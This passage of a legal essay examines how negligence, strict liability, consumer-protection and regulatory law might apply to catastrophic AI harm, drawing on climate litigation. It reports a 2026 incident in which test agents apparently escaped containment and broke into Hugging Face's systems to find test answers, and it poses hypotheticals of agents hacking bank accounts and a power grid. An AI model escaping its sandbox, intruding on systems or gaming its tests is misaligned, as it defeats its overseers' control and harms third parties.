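# Applying Existing Tort and Statutory Law to Catastrophic Harm Caused by AI

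## What existing law must do when the harm is new

Liability for AI catastrophe is the law that determines who must pay, and whom a court can stop, when an AI system causes or threatens death or destruction on a large scale. No country has a general code for it, so claimants and courts start from the law of negligence, strict liability, public nuisance, computer intrusion and consumer protection, which judges and legislators made for other harms. Most of the suits so far are American, and the usual defendants are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

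A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can award damages or make an order. Negligence is the most general tort, and a claimant must prove four things to establish it. The defendant owed the claimant a *duty* to take reasonable care. The defendant *breached* that duty by doing less than a reasonably careful person or company would have done. The breach *caused* the harm, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it and that the link between the two is close enough to make liability fair (lawyers call this second requirement proximate cause). And the claimant suffered *damage* of a kind that the law compensates, which includes injury to people and property but often excludes purely financial loss. Strict liability, which courts reserve for a few unusually dangerous activities and some defective products, removes the need to prove carelessness,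 but the claimant must still prove cause and damage.

RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* covers three remedies: compensatory damages, which make good a loss; punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct; and injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. Unlike damages, an injunction can come before the harm, which makes it attractive where the harm might be too large for anyone to pay for. However, the claimant then has to persuade a judge about something that has not happened yet.

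### How old law reaches new facts

Tort law in the United States, Britain and most of the Commonwealth is mainly common law, which consists of rules that judges make case by case and later judges follow. Statutes are laws that legislatures enact. Common law and statutes come to apply to new harms in different ways.

A judge with an unfamiliar case looks for similar decided cases and asks whether the differences matter. This can work for AI because the basic duty of care never depended on a particular technology. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk of injury or property damage, even without a contract. AI developers therefore had this duty before any court had considered a language model, and the first judgment about an AI disaster will apply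 to earlier conduct. It is much less clear what the duty requires of developers in practice.

When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, he compared AI to cars and toys. He told reporters that the same simple rule applies to all of them: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Legal Reader, *California Files New Lawsuit Against OpenAI After Hugging Face Hack*). The comparison supports a duty to use safeguards but does not establish which safeguards are proper for AI. Cars and toys are also products that a maker sells, and the model chiefly at issue in the suit was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a car that leaves the test track would be a closer comparison.

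Defendants can also draw analogies. Some American courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability socially undesirable. Van der Merwe and colleagues think states could divide over the misuse of AI as they have over guns. Courts have also mostly declined to treat software as a "product" unless it comes inside a physical one, so it is uncertain whether products liability applies to AI models.

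Courts can apply statutes to new facts when the wording is general. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. That phrase neither mentions nor excludes AI, so a judge has to decide whether testing a dangerous model behind weak barriers is an unfair practice. Anti-hacking statutes pose a similar problem because their drafters had human intruders in mind. Statutes can also affect negligence cases. If a defendant has violated a statute that protects people against the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of breach. A new safety law can therefore change what negligence requires even if it doesn't mention damages. Courts also give considerable weight to departures from industry safety standards.

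Legislators can amend the law when neither analogy nor its general wording covers a new harm. In November 2025, a coalition of 36 state attorneys general asked Congress to let states keep the power to apply existing laws to AI and to make new ones, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

Common law develops through decided cases, and this weakness matters more for catastrophes than for ordinary accidents. Tort claims can take years or decades to reach judgment, and the parties settle the great majority of viable ones first, which leaves no precedent. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose frontier models. The suits of 2026 have begun to bring developers' liability before the courts, but most still rest on untested allegations. A catastrophe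 could easily happen before the first appellate ruling on what developers must do to prevent one.

### How large a harm is catastrophic

California has put numbers on the idea. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, followed a stricter bill that the governor had vetoed, and the law firm Goodwin (2025) dates its effect from 1 January 2026. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive of AI legislation, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on or with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes from a single incident. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or the damage to or loss of property exceeds $1 billion. The incident must also involve the model in at least one of these:

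- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- conduct without meaningful human oversight that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evasion of the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information already public in much the same form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A frontier model here means one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

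This definition of risk appears in a statute that requires developers to publish and report information but gives victims no right to compensation. The legislature stated that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. "Due care" is a term from negligence law, but the statute did not change that law.

The wording about property also changed before enactment. An earlier version, recorded in a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, set the threshold at more than 100 people or $1 billion in "damage to rights in money or property". Legislators halved the number of people and dropped the reference to money. Under the earlier version, income that a business lost while its suppliers were out of action arguably counted toward the $1 billion. That argument is harder to make under the enacted text, though still possible because the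 text defines property to include intangible property. The enacted threshold is therefore close to tort law's traditional distinction between property damage and purely financial loss.

Catastrophic harm, on a slightly looser version of the same scale, starts at roughly dozens of deaths or a billion dollars in losses from one event and extends to human extinction.

### Accident, failure and misuse

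Such a harm can arise while a developer is still building or testing a model, when an agent that customers already use fails, or when someone deliberately does damage with a model's help. (An agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many steps on a computer without a human directing each one.) Van der Merwe and colleagues give a hypothetical case of each, and the legal difficulty differs in each.

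In one scenario of careless development, researchers assessing a model prompt it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a hole in the developer's containment and spreads to millions of machines. There is no user to blame, and the victims may never have dealt with the developer, so the focus is on the developer's own precautions.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a deployed agent causes the harm. For example, a user might tell a model to make money, and the model might break into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. Both are possible defendants, and each has a reason to blame the other. Much will depend on whether the developer should have foreseen that general kind of behaviour.

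The hypothetical criminal builds a destructive worm that would have been out of reach without a model released with no careful evaluation or effective safeguards. The developer will argue that the criminal caused the damage, but modern courts tend to accept that argument only where the misuse was unforeseeable, and AI companies have themselves publicly warned of misuse. In a related real case, British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. Failing to report a user is a different wrong from giving a user the means to cause harm, so the province will need its own argument for a duty to report.

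### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, two years after the careless-development case appeared in print, something close to it happened. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment built to keep them off the open internet. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to their test. According to California's complaint, as reported in Clubic's *OpenAI aurait perdu le contrôle de ses agents IA*, about 1,200 agents had used an improvised shared message board and nearly 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face's investigators recovered a record of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including roughly two and a half days of activity inside the company's infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After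 Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were behind it. OpenAI (2026) identified them as its own on 21 July.

The damage was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials (its services' keys and passwords). The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. IBTimes UK reports that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets apparently linked to cybersecurity tests. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset and had used accounts on four other services. No one reported a death or an injury. The best available measure of the cost is two weeks of full-time work for Hugging Face's security team. If that team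 had 50 members at $10,000 a week each (an assumption, and probably a generous one), the work cost $1 million, a thousandth of SB 53's $1 billion threshold for property damage.

OpenAI's admissions matter more than the bill. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, the company wrote that the incident "should never have occurred". It had not extended to these tests all the safeguards that it applies to its public models. One of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, and the company accepted in hindsight that some early signals should have prompted an earlier response. It also said that the monitoring system it had in place by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In a later experiment, it found that running the models with the software and instructions that surround the public ChatGPT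 could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

This material is about as good as a claimant could hope for on breach and cause, but none of it concedes negligence. Even a careful company might fail to prevent an event that should never have happened, and OpenAI stressed that it had tested the environment beforehand and that the agents got through previously unknown flaws. In July the company called the incident "unprecedented", while California calls it "entirely foreseeable", as *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports. Much depends on which description a court accepts, because defendants seldom pay for harm that nobody could have foreseen. OpenAI also called the event a "warning shot", which may do the industry more harm in the long run because it makes the next incident very hard to call unforeseeable.

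Outside sources confirm only part of this history. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) took its account of the missed signals from OpenAI's technical report. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Claims about what OpenAI knew in May and June therefore rest largely on its own account and its opponents' allegations.

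Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI. At the end of July, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for full records of the agents' activity and $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences (Jacobs, 2026, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI in September (ABC News, *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*), and the state of California sued in November. Both want court orders that would change how OpenAI behaves in future.

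The loss in these cases was small, but the incident is the closest on record to the accident that worries people, the defendant has published many of the central facts, and investigators can trace nearly every action from test to victim. The size of the loss also matters little in a suit meant to prevent future harm. California argues in its complaint that the practices that led to a two-week clean-up could next time lead to something far worse, such as attacks on power grids, hospitals and financial institutions. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the state "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet tested the allegations.

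### An invented case: the power outage

The real incident cost so little that it barely tests the law of damages. The following hypothetical case, in which all the numbers are invented, tests it much more.

A frontier developer is testing an agent when it escapes and disables the company that operates a region's electricity supply, causing $30 billion in losses. Of this, $4 billion is death, injury and property damage. The other $26 billion is pure economic loss, meaning financial loss to people and firms who suffered no injury to themselves or their property, such as a factory that stood idle or a shop that could not take payments. The developer had skipped a precaution that would have cost $20 million a year and cut the yearly probability of such an outage from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. The developer can pay at most $10 billion.

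The outage exceeds SB 53's threshold however the $4 billion is split between property damage and death or injury. If property damage were less than $1 billion, death and injury would account for more than $3 billion, and 50 victims could account for that sum only if their losses averaged more than $60 million each.

The skipped precaution would have prevented, on average, one outage in 1,250 years, so in any given year a developer that left it out would almost certainly have saved $20 million without an outage. If an outage did happen, the developer's $10 billion would fully compensate for the deaths, injuries and property damage, but would cover only a third of the total loss. Lost business makes up by far the largest share of that total, and negligence claims for it are the ones that most often fail. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms on the ground that it would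 be "enormous" or "indeterminate", as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, and that description fits liability for $26 billion in lost business across a region.

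## The routes climate claimants took and what each achieved

Anyone who wants a company to pay for a loss like the power outage, or to prevent one, first has to decide what kind of case to bring. Climate claimants have faced that choice for more than twenty years, and they too have relied on old law written with much smaller harms in mind. They have tried six main routes.

| Route | Legal hook | Leading case | Result | Remedy obtained |
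|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute enforced through a regulator | US Clean Air Act | *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) | Claimants won | The agency had to reconsider its refusal to regulate greenhouse gases |
| Nuisance and other torts against emitters | Property and nuisance law | *Lliuya v. RWE* (Germany, 2025) | Lost on the facts; liability possible in principle | None |
| Deception | Consumer-protection law | *Greenpeace France v. TotalEnergies* (2025) | Claimants won | Order to withdraw misleading statements |
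| General duty of care | Unwritten standard of care in Dutch tort law | *Milieudefensie v. Shell* (2021, 2024) | Duty upheld, emissions target dropped; further appeal pending | None at present |
| Constitutional or human rights | European Convention on Human Rights | *Urgenda v. Netherlands* (2015–2019) | Claimants won | Order to cut national emissions by at least 25% |
| New cost-recovery statutes | Acts that charge fossil-fuel producers for climate costs | Vermont and New York acts (2024) | Under legal challenge | No payments yet |

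Climate claimants have won their strongest orders against governments. Their most successful claims against companies have been about the companies' public statements, while claims about the companies' emissions have fared much worse.

### How often claimants win

The London School of Economics' annual *Global Trends in Climate Change Litigation* (Setzer and Higham, June 2026) found more than 3,600 climate cases since 1986 in 62 countries, including 2,078 in the United States. Litigants filed 249 cases in 2025.

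The total is much higher than the number of cases against polluters. It includes any case before a court or similar body in which climate science, policy or law is a material issue, and around 12% of the 2025 filings were attempts to block or reverse climate action. The survey therefore concentrates on "strategic" cases, in which the claimants want to influence public debate or other people's conduct as well as win, and sorts them by what the claimants ask for. Four of its categories matter most here.

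| Type of case | Filed 2015–2025 | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges to a government's overall climate policy | At least 163 | 49 reached a country's highest court: 18 outcomes good for climate action, 31 bad |
| Damages claims against companies for contributing to global warming | At least 43 | No damages |
| Suits to change a company's overall conduct | At least 25 | No order in force |
| Misleading climate claims | At least 226 | More than 65% of decided cases went the claimants' way |

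These success rates depend on judgments about which outcomes help the climate, and settlements are often classed as neutral. The figures for the highest courts also leave out every case that ended in a lower court. The record against companies is clearer. Since 2020, courts have made significant preliminary rulings in 30 of the damages and conduct cases and let half of them proceed. Only two, *Lliuya* and *Shell*, have reached findings of fact, and the claimants have so far lost both.

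The survey covers events up to May 2026, and one later ruling qualifies it. On 25 June a Paris court ordered TotalEnergies to account for the emissions from customers who burn its oil and gas, according to Euronews' *Paris court orders TotalEnergies to account for customers' emissions* (2026). The court let the company choose how to respond, and judges will then assess whether the response is adequate, as Columbia Law School's *New Zealand Legislates Away Climate Tort, Part I* explains. The court relied on a statute that requires large companies to exercise due diligence, so the French legislature had already imposed some of the duty that claimants elsewhere ask judges to recognize.

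### A duty of care without a number

Dutch tort law, much like negligence, holds everyone to an unwritten standard of care that judges define. In 2019 Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, relied on this standard to sue Shell, with the support of more than 17,000 citizens. It argued that the human rights to life and family life help to define what a company owes other people, according to TRT World's *Hague court reverses major ruling against Shell, a blow to climate justice*. The district court in The Hague agreed in 2021 and ordered Shell to cut its emissions, including those from customers' use of its fuel, by 45% from 2019 levels by the end of 2030.

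In November 2024 the appeal court cancelled the order but upheld Shell's duty to reduce its emissions. It also held that obeying the regulations is not a complete defence. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Milieudefensie hoopt dat Hoge Raad Shell dwingt tot CO2-reductie*, the court would not set a percentage because scientists did not sufficiently agree on what an individual company must do, and because an order might achieve nothing, since other companies could take over Shell's fuel sales.

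The Dutch Supreme Court heard the further appeal on 22 May 2026. According to the claimants' account in Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Milieudefensie en Shell treffen elkaar bij Hoge Raad voor zitting Klimaatzaak*, Milieudefensie's lawyer, Roger Cox, argued that the judges should have treated the spread of scientific estimates as a reasonable range from which to choose a percentage. Shell maintains that courts should not set such percentages for individual companies. The Supreme Court will decide only whether the appeal court applied the law correctly, and observers expect its judgment in the first half of 2027.

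Both of the appeal court's reasons would be weaker in an AI case. Experts disagree about how safe frontier development has to be, just as they disagree about Shell's fair share of emissions cuts, but a judge in the power-outage example could order the developer to adopt the $20 million precaution it had skipped without deciding how much risk society should accept from AI. The argument about competitors also fails if the order concerns containment. A rival's petrol warms the planet as much as Shell's does, but making one developer secure its tests does not cause another developer's agents to escape. The argument applies again if the claimant asks a court to stop a company from building a model, because a competitor might then build it.

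New Zealand's highest court let a similar claim go to trial, but the legislature then abolished it. In 2019 Mike Smith, a Māori climate leader, sued seven companies, including the dairy co-operative Fonterra, and later dropped one of them. Together the seven produced about a third of the country's emissions. Smith relied on public nuisance, negligence and a new tort of damage to the climate system. He asked for declarations and for injunctions that would bring the companies to net zero by 2050, but not for money.

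The Court of Appeal struck out all three claims in 2021. It thought that deciding who should cut emissions, and by how much, meant weighing the interests of many people who could not take part in the case. The Supreme Court unanimously restored the claims in February 2024. It drew on old cases about sewage and polluted waterways to hold that someone who contributes to a collective harm may be liable for a share of it, even when the harm is global. But the judges decided only that the claims were arguable, and a 15-week trial was due to begin in April 2027.

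That trial will not take place, because on 18 August 2026 Parliament voted 67 to 53 to bar courts from finding anyone liable in tort for the climate effects of greenhouse gas emissions, in existing as well as future cases. *New Zealand's Shameful Climate Tort Law* (Bookman, 2026) calls this the first national law to rule out such liability comprehensively. The justice minister, Paul Goldsmith, said that Smith's case risked creating a regime "that contradicts the framework Parliament has already enacted" (National Party, *Government clarifies climate change tort law*, 2026). Smith had earlier described such cases as "the normal legal system being applied to modern climate harm" (Te Ao Māori News, *Government climate law change triggers backlash over access to justice*, 2026).

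Goldsmith's argument was reasonable for emissions cuts, which New Zealand already manages through a trading scheme and national budgets, but much weaker for compensation. Neither the trading scheme nor the budgets compensate people harmed by climate change, and as Columbia Law School points out, the new law closed the courts to them without offering an alternative.

Few countries have AI regulation as developed as emissions trading, so a government that wanted to copy New Zealand would find it harder to argue that existing regulation is enough. The companies also told ministers in 2024 that the case was creating uncertainty for investors, and they sent a draft amendment. AI developers could easily do the same as soon as a claim against them looks likely to succeed.

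An Australian appeal court rejected a duty of care without any legislation from Parliament. In *Sharma v. Minister for the Environment*, eight teenagers tried to stop the minister from approving the expansion of a coal mine. In May 2021 a Federal Court judge found that she owed Australian children a duty to take reasonable care to avoid killing or injuring them through the mine's emissions, but he refused to forbid the approval. Three appeal judges unanimously reversed him in March 2022, each for different reasons. One thought the issue was a matter of high policy unsuitable for a court. Another found too little connection between the minister and the children, and feared liability to an indeterminate number of people. The third held that the environmental statute did not create the kind of relationship that a duty requires.

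*Sharma* concerned a government that permitted a danger, so it is a better guide to a suit against a public body that licensed an AI system than to one against the developer. A developer cannot easily argue that its own test procedures are matters of high policy, but it can object that its liability would be indeterminate. That objection would be a serious obstacle for the businesses that lost $26 billion in the power-outage example.

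### Rights against governments

*Urgenda* began as a duty-of-care case and became a rights case. In June 2015 the district court in The Hague found the Dutch state negligent for doing too little about climate change. It ordered the state to cut national emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020, the bottom of the 25% to 40% range that the United Nations' climate science panel had given for developed countries. The appeal court upheld the order in 2018, relying on the rights to life and to private and family life, and the Supreme Court agreed in December 2019. Dutch emissions in 2020 were just over 25% below the 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic. Cox wants the court in *Shell* to follow *Urgenda*.

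The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in April 2024. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, an association of older Swiss women complained that their government's weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heat. The court held that governments must work out a national carbon budget or an equivalent and set targets consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C. It left Switzerland to choose the measures. It let the association bring the claim but not the individual women, because they could not show that climate change affected them severely enough. On the same day it dismissed two other climate cases.

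National judges have started to apply the ruling. In January 2026 the district court in The Hague held that the Netherlands had violated the rights of people on Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. It gave the state 18 months to put absolute emissions targets into national law, according to Mondaq's *Hague District Court Rules The State Of The Netherlands Must Adopt Absolute*. The state appealed and asked not to have to comply until the appeal was decided. Dagblad010's *Hof* (2026) reports that the appeal court refused on 24 November, except for aviation and shipping.

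American results depend heavily on which constitution the claimants use. Montana's constitution expressly guarantees a clean and healthful environment. In *Held v. Montana*, 16 young people used that guarantee to challenge a state law that stopped officials from considering greenhouse gases when reviewing projects. A judge struck the law down in 2023, and the state's supreme court upheld her decision in December 2024. The claimants did not win money or an order to cut emissions.

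The federal constitution has no such clause. In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young people argued that the constitution's protection of life and liberty includes a right to a stable climate. In 2020 a federal appeal court held by two votes to one that they lacked standing, the personal stake a claimant needs to sue. The majority accepted that climate change was injuring some of them, but thought a judge had no power to order and supervise the national plan needed to help them. The claimants made further attempts to revive the case, but the US Supreme Court declined to hear it in March 2025.

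In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court, gave an advisory opinion on states' climate duties to one another and their people. It found that governments are legally required to make stringent emissions cuts and to regulate private companies. An advisory opinion is not binding like a judgment, but lawyers can cite it in national courts, and claimants in a second Dutch suit against Shell already do. In May 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 8 to welcome the opinion, with the United States voting against.

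A rights claim over AI would be harder to establish than the European climate claims were. Those judgments rely on decades of official science and on temperature goals that governments adopted, and no comparable agreement exists on how likely an AI catastrophe is or how much risk is tolerable. *Held* may be easier to copy, since a claimant there needed only a suitable right and a statute that forbade officials to consider the danger.

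### Why American claimants turned to deception

In the first American climate suits against companies, states, cities and an Alaskan village sued power and oil companies over their emissions under federal nuisance law. In *AEP* and *Kivalina*, the federal courts held that the Clean Air Act had displaced that law. Claimants then turned to state law and increasingly sued over what the companies had told the public. Setzer and Higham count more than 30 suits against fossil-fuel companies and related defendants over the past decade, most brought by cities or states. Many allege a long campaign of disinformation.

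Suing over deception instead of emissions had several advantages. A judge can decide whether a company lied about its product without deciding how much carbon dioxide it may emit, the policy question that defeated earlier cases. States have traditionally handled consumer protection, so federal pollution law less clearly blocks these claims. In 2015, journalists published documents about Exxon's early climate research, which gave claimants the kind of evidence that had worked against tobacco companies. An attorney general who sues under a consumer statute can often obtain penalties without proving that the deception caused a particular flood.

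Many plaintiffs still ask for the cost of climate damage, however, and the more they ask for, the more their suits look like claims about emissions, which is how the companies describe them. The US Supreme Court agreed in February 2026 to hear *Suncor v. Boulder*, and its ruling could end many of these suits.

Deception claims can also discourage disclosure, because a company can avoid them by saying less. After a Brazilian consumer group asked the airline GOL about the carbon offsets it sold to passengers, the company ended the programme and deleted its publicity, though the group still sued. The danger is greater for AI. Much of what outsiders know about the Hugging Face incident comes from OpenAI's own reports, and a developer that expected a lawyer to go through every sentence would probably have published less. Mandatory reporting under laws such as SB 53 reduces this problem, because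 failing to report is also a violation.

### What AI claimants have filed so far

Tort is the most common route. Tort suits include British Columbia's over the school shooting and those brought by families against chatbot makers over the deaths of users. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for negligence and defective design. These cases will help decide what developers owe the public, but each concerns harm to or by an individual user.

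The two suits over the Hugging Face incident concern events closer to catastrophe. California's suit partly resembles the regulatory route, because a public official is enforcing state law, and partly the deception route, because the Unfair Competition Law also covers fraud. But it mainly targets how OpenAI tested its models. AI claimants have therefore directly challenged the defendant's conduct, an approach American climate claimants largely retreated from. They can do so, at least for now, because no federal statute governs AI as the Clean Air Act governs emissions.

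The other routes have no known counterpart in catastrophic AI risk. No one appears to have sued to make a regulator control frontier models, or claimed that a government violated human rights by leaving them uncontrolled. No legislature has passed a law to recover the costs of an AI disaster, and no such disaster has happened yet.

### What a lost case can do

Failed claims sometimes help later claimants. In *Lliuya*, a German court rejected a Peruvian farmer's claim against RWE because the flood risk to his house was too low, but accepted that a large emitter could be liable in principle. Farmers from Pakistan have since sued RWE and a cement maker over floods that had already ruined their livelihoods, so they don't have to prove a future risk. More than 100 Filipinos are suing Shell in London over a typhoon. Milieudefensie lost its first case against Shell, but the judges said that Shell's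 planned investments in new oil and gas fields might be at odds with what society can reasonably expect of it. Milieudefensie's second case builds on that remark.

It is harder to show that such cases change what companies do. Milieudefensie itself complains that Shell has expanded its fossil-fuel business since the 2024 judgment, which recognised the company's duty to cut emissions. The outcome in New Zealand was worse, because Smith's success in the Supreme Court led to a law that leaves later claimants in a weaker legal position than he had at the start.

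*Lessons from a Distorted Metaphor* (Bouwer, 2020) criticises the search for the "holy grail" of climate litigation, a term used for large private-law suits against polluters. Bouwer accepts that these suits have heroic aspects, but argues that their effects are complex and hard to understand, and that lawyers need to think more carefully about what the suits are for and what would count as victory or defeat. Some of the research she cites found that tort law deters environmental harm only weakly, and one behavioural study found no effect on conduct. Elsewhere she has drawn attention to "everyday" climate litigation, the routine disputes that seldom make headlines.

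Bouwer also quotes the legal scholar Douglas Kysar, who advised climate claimants in 2011 to start from a past injury and use it to seek an injunction against future harm. The Hugging Face suits follow much the same plan, with a two-week clean-up as the injury. They could fail for reasons that have little to do with AI safety, such as the wording of a consumer statute or who may sue under it. Relying on them alone to develop this area of law would therefore be unwise. Ordinary disputes over hacked servers, leaked data and injured users are cheaper to bring, and they would give judges some practice in deciding what a careful developer does before they have to decide it in a case about a catastrophe.

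## Asking a regulator to act under a statute it already has

A claimant who takes the regulatory route sues an agency that has refused to use a power the claimant believes a statute already gives it. The claimant does not have to prove that a company was careless. *Massachusetts v. EPA* is the model for such a case, and an AI claimant would have to repeat most of its steps.

### From petition to duty

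In October 1999, 19 private organisations petitioned the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. Section 202 of the Clean Air Act requires the agency's head to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in his judgment, contributes to pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare".

The agency collected more than 50,000 public comments and refused in September 2003. It thought that the Act gave it no authority over climate change, and that acting would be unwise even if it had the authority, because some scientific uncertainty remained and the President preferred research and voluntary programmes. Its argument about authority relied on a ruling from 2000 that had stopped the Food and Drug Administration from regulating tobacco under its general power over drugs. The agency reasoned that climate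 change mattered even more than tobacco, so Congress would have mentioned it specifically if it had meant the Act to cover it.

Several states joined the petitioners in court. In *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that Massachusetts had standing because it was losing coastline, and that the agency was wrong on both points.

The Act defines an air pollutant as "any air pollution agent", including any physical or chemical substance that enters the outside air, and carbon dioxide plainly fits. Climate science was at an early stage when Congress drafted the section in 1970, and the subject barely came up in debate. The majority thought this made no difference, because Congress had chosen broad language so that new science would not make the Act obsolete. The judges also refused to infer anything from later Congresses' failure to pass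 emissions limits, since that could not show what an earlier Congress had meant. However, Congress had defined "welfare" to include effects on weather and climate, and an AI claimant is unlikely to find such a helpful phrase in an old statute.

The majority distinguished the tobacco case on two grounds. Classifying tobacco as a drug would have forced the FDA to ban it, whereas the EPA would only regulate emissions and would have to give carmakers time to develop the technology. The FDA had also denied for decades that it had power over tobacco, while the EPA's general counsel had said in 1998 that the EPA could regulate these emissions. An AI claimant should therefore ask for safeguards instead of a ban, and choose an agency that has never denied having the authority.

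On the second point, the majority held that "judgment" meant a judgment about danger. The agency could decline to regulate if it found that greenhouse gases did not contribute to climate change or reasonably explained why it could not decide, but not because it preferred another policy. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that the Act "says nothing at all about the reasons" for which the agency may put off making a judgment. The Court required the agency to give reasons that the statute allowed, but did not order it to find a danger or regulate anyone.

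The agency made its endangerment finding in 2009 and issued its first vehicle standards in 2010, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026). The standards came about eleven years after the petition. At the same speed, an AI petition filed in 2027 would lead to the first rules around 2038.

### Three later limits

The first limit came from the same statute. After the 2007 ruling, the EPA concluded that greenhouse gases also triggered the Act's permit rules for factories and other fixed sites. Those rules apply to sites that emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. These thresholds are sensible for soot but very low for carbon dioxide, so the number of sites needing operating permits would have risen from fewer than 15,000 to about 6 million. The agency tried to avoid this by raising the thresholds. In *Utility Air Regulatory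 Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the agency could not change them, and that "air pollutant" could have a narrower meaning in this part of the Act. The Court still let the agency control greenhouse gases at large sites that needed permits for other pollutants anyway. A court can therefore narrow a broad definition if applying it to a new harm would make the rest of the statute unworkable.

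In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the EPA had relied on the phrase "best system of emission reduction" in the Clean Air Act to justify a plan to move electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. The Supreme Court held that an agency claiming a power of vast economic and political significance needs clear authorisation from Congress, a rule known as the major questions doctrine. The majority also gave weight to Congress's repeated refusal to enact similar programmes. The doctrine revives much of the argument that the EPA lost in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). A regulator that used an old statute to license every frontier training run would face the same objection. A requirement to contain dangerous tests would be easier to defend because it resembles ordinary safety regulation.

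Until 2024, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended that practice, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. This makes it harder for a regulator to defend a broad reading of its powers, but it can help a petitioner when a regulator says it has no power to act. In 2007, Scalia wanted to defer to the EPA's narrow definition of a pollutant, and a judge could not rely on such deference today.

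### The repeal of the endangerment finding

The EPA repealed the 2009 finding and all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles on 12 February 2026. The repeal took effect on 20 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *EPA finalizes landmark rescission of 2009 GHG endangerment finding for motor vehicles*. It left in place separate findings for aircraft engines and fixed sites, as Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations* notes.

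The agency did not claim that greenhouse gases are harmless. It had proposed new scientific findings as an alternative ground but declined to make them in the final rule (DLA Piper, 2026). EPA's *Final Rule* (2026), a summary of its legal case, argues that section 202 gives no authority to set vehicle standards to address global climate change, and that such standards would not materially affect the climate anyway. The summary describes the 2007 ruling as a decision that greenhouse gases are air pollutants, but omits the majority's express holding that the agency "has the statutory authority to regulate" their emission from new vehicles.

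Jonathan Adler, a law professor who once drafted a brief for the agency's reading of the Act, thinks this omission is fatal. He argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026) that the Supreme Court has already rejected that reading, that it rarely reconsiders its interpretations of statutes, and that *Loper Bright* expressly left earlier holdings in place. His view carries extra weight because he would prefer the agency to be right. However, Nilsen reports in *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate* (2026) that three of the four dissenters from 2007 are still on the court, but none of the five justices in the majority is. If the current court accepts the repeal, only Congress could restore the agency's power.

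Seventeen health and environmental groups challenged the repeal on 18 February, and a coalition of 24 states and many local governments followed on 19 March, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. Watts Up With That?, a blog hostile to climate regulation, complained in August that the federal appeal court in Washington had still not set a timetable for the main arguments (*D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, 2026). On 5 October the court refused to suspend the repeal while young claimants pursue their challenge (Lotshaw, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*, 2026).

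### Looking for a similar statute

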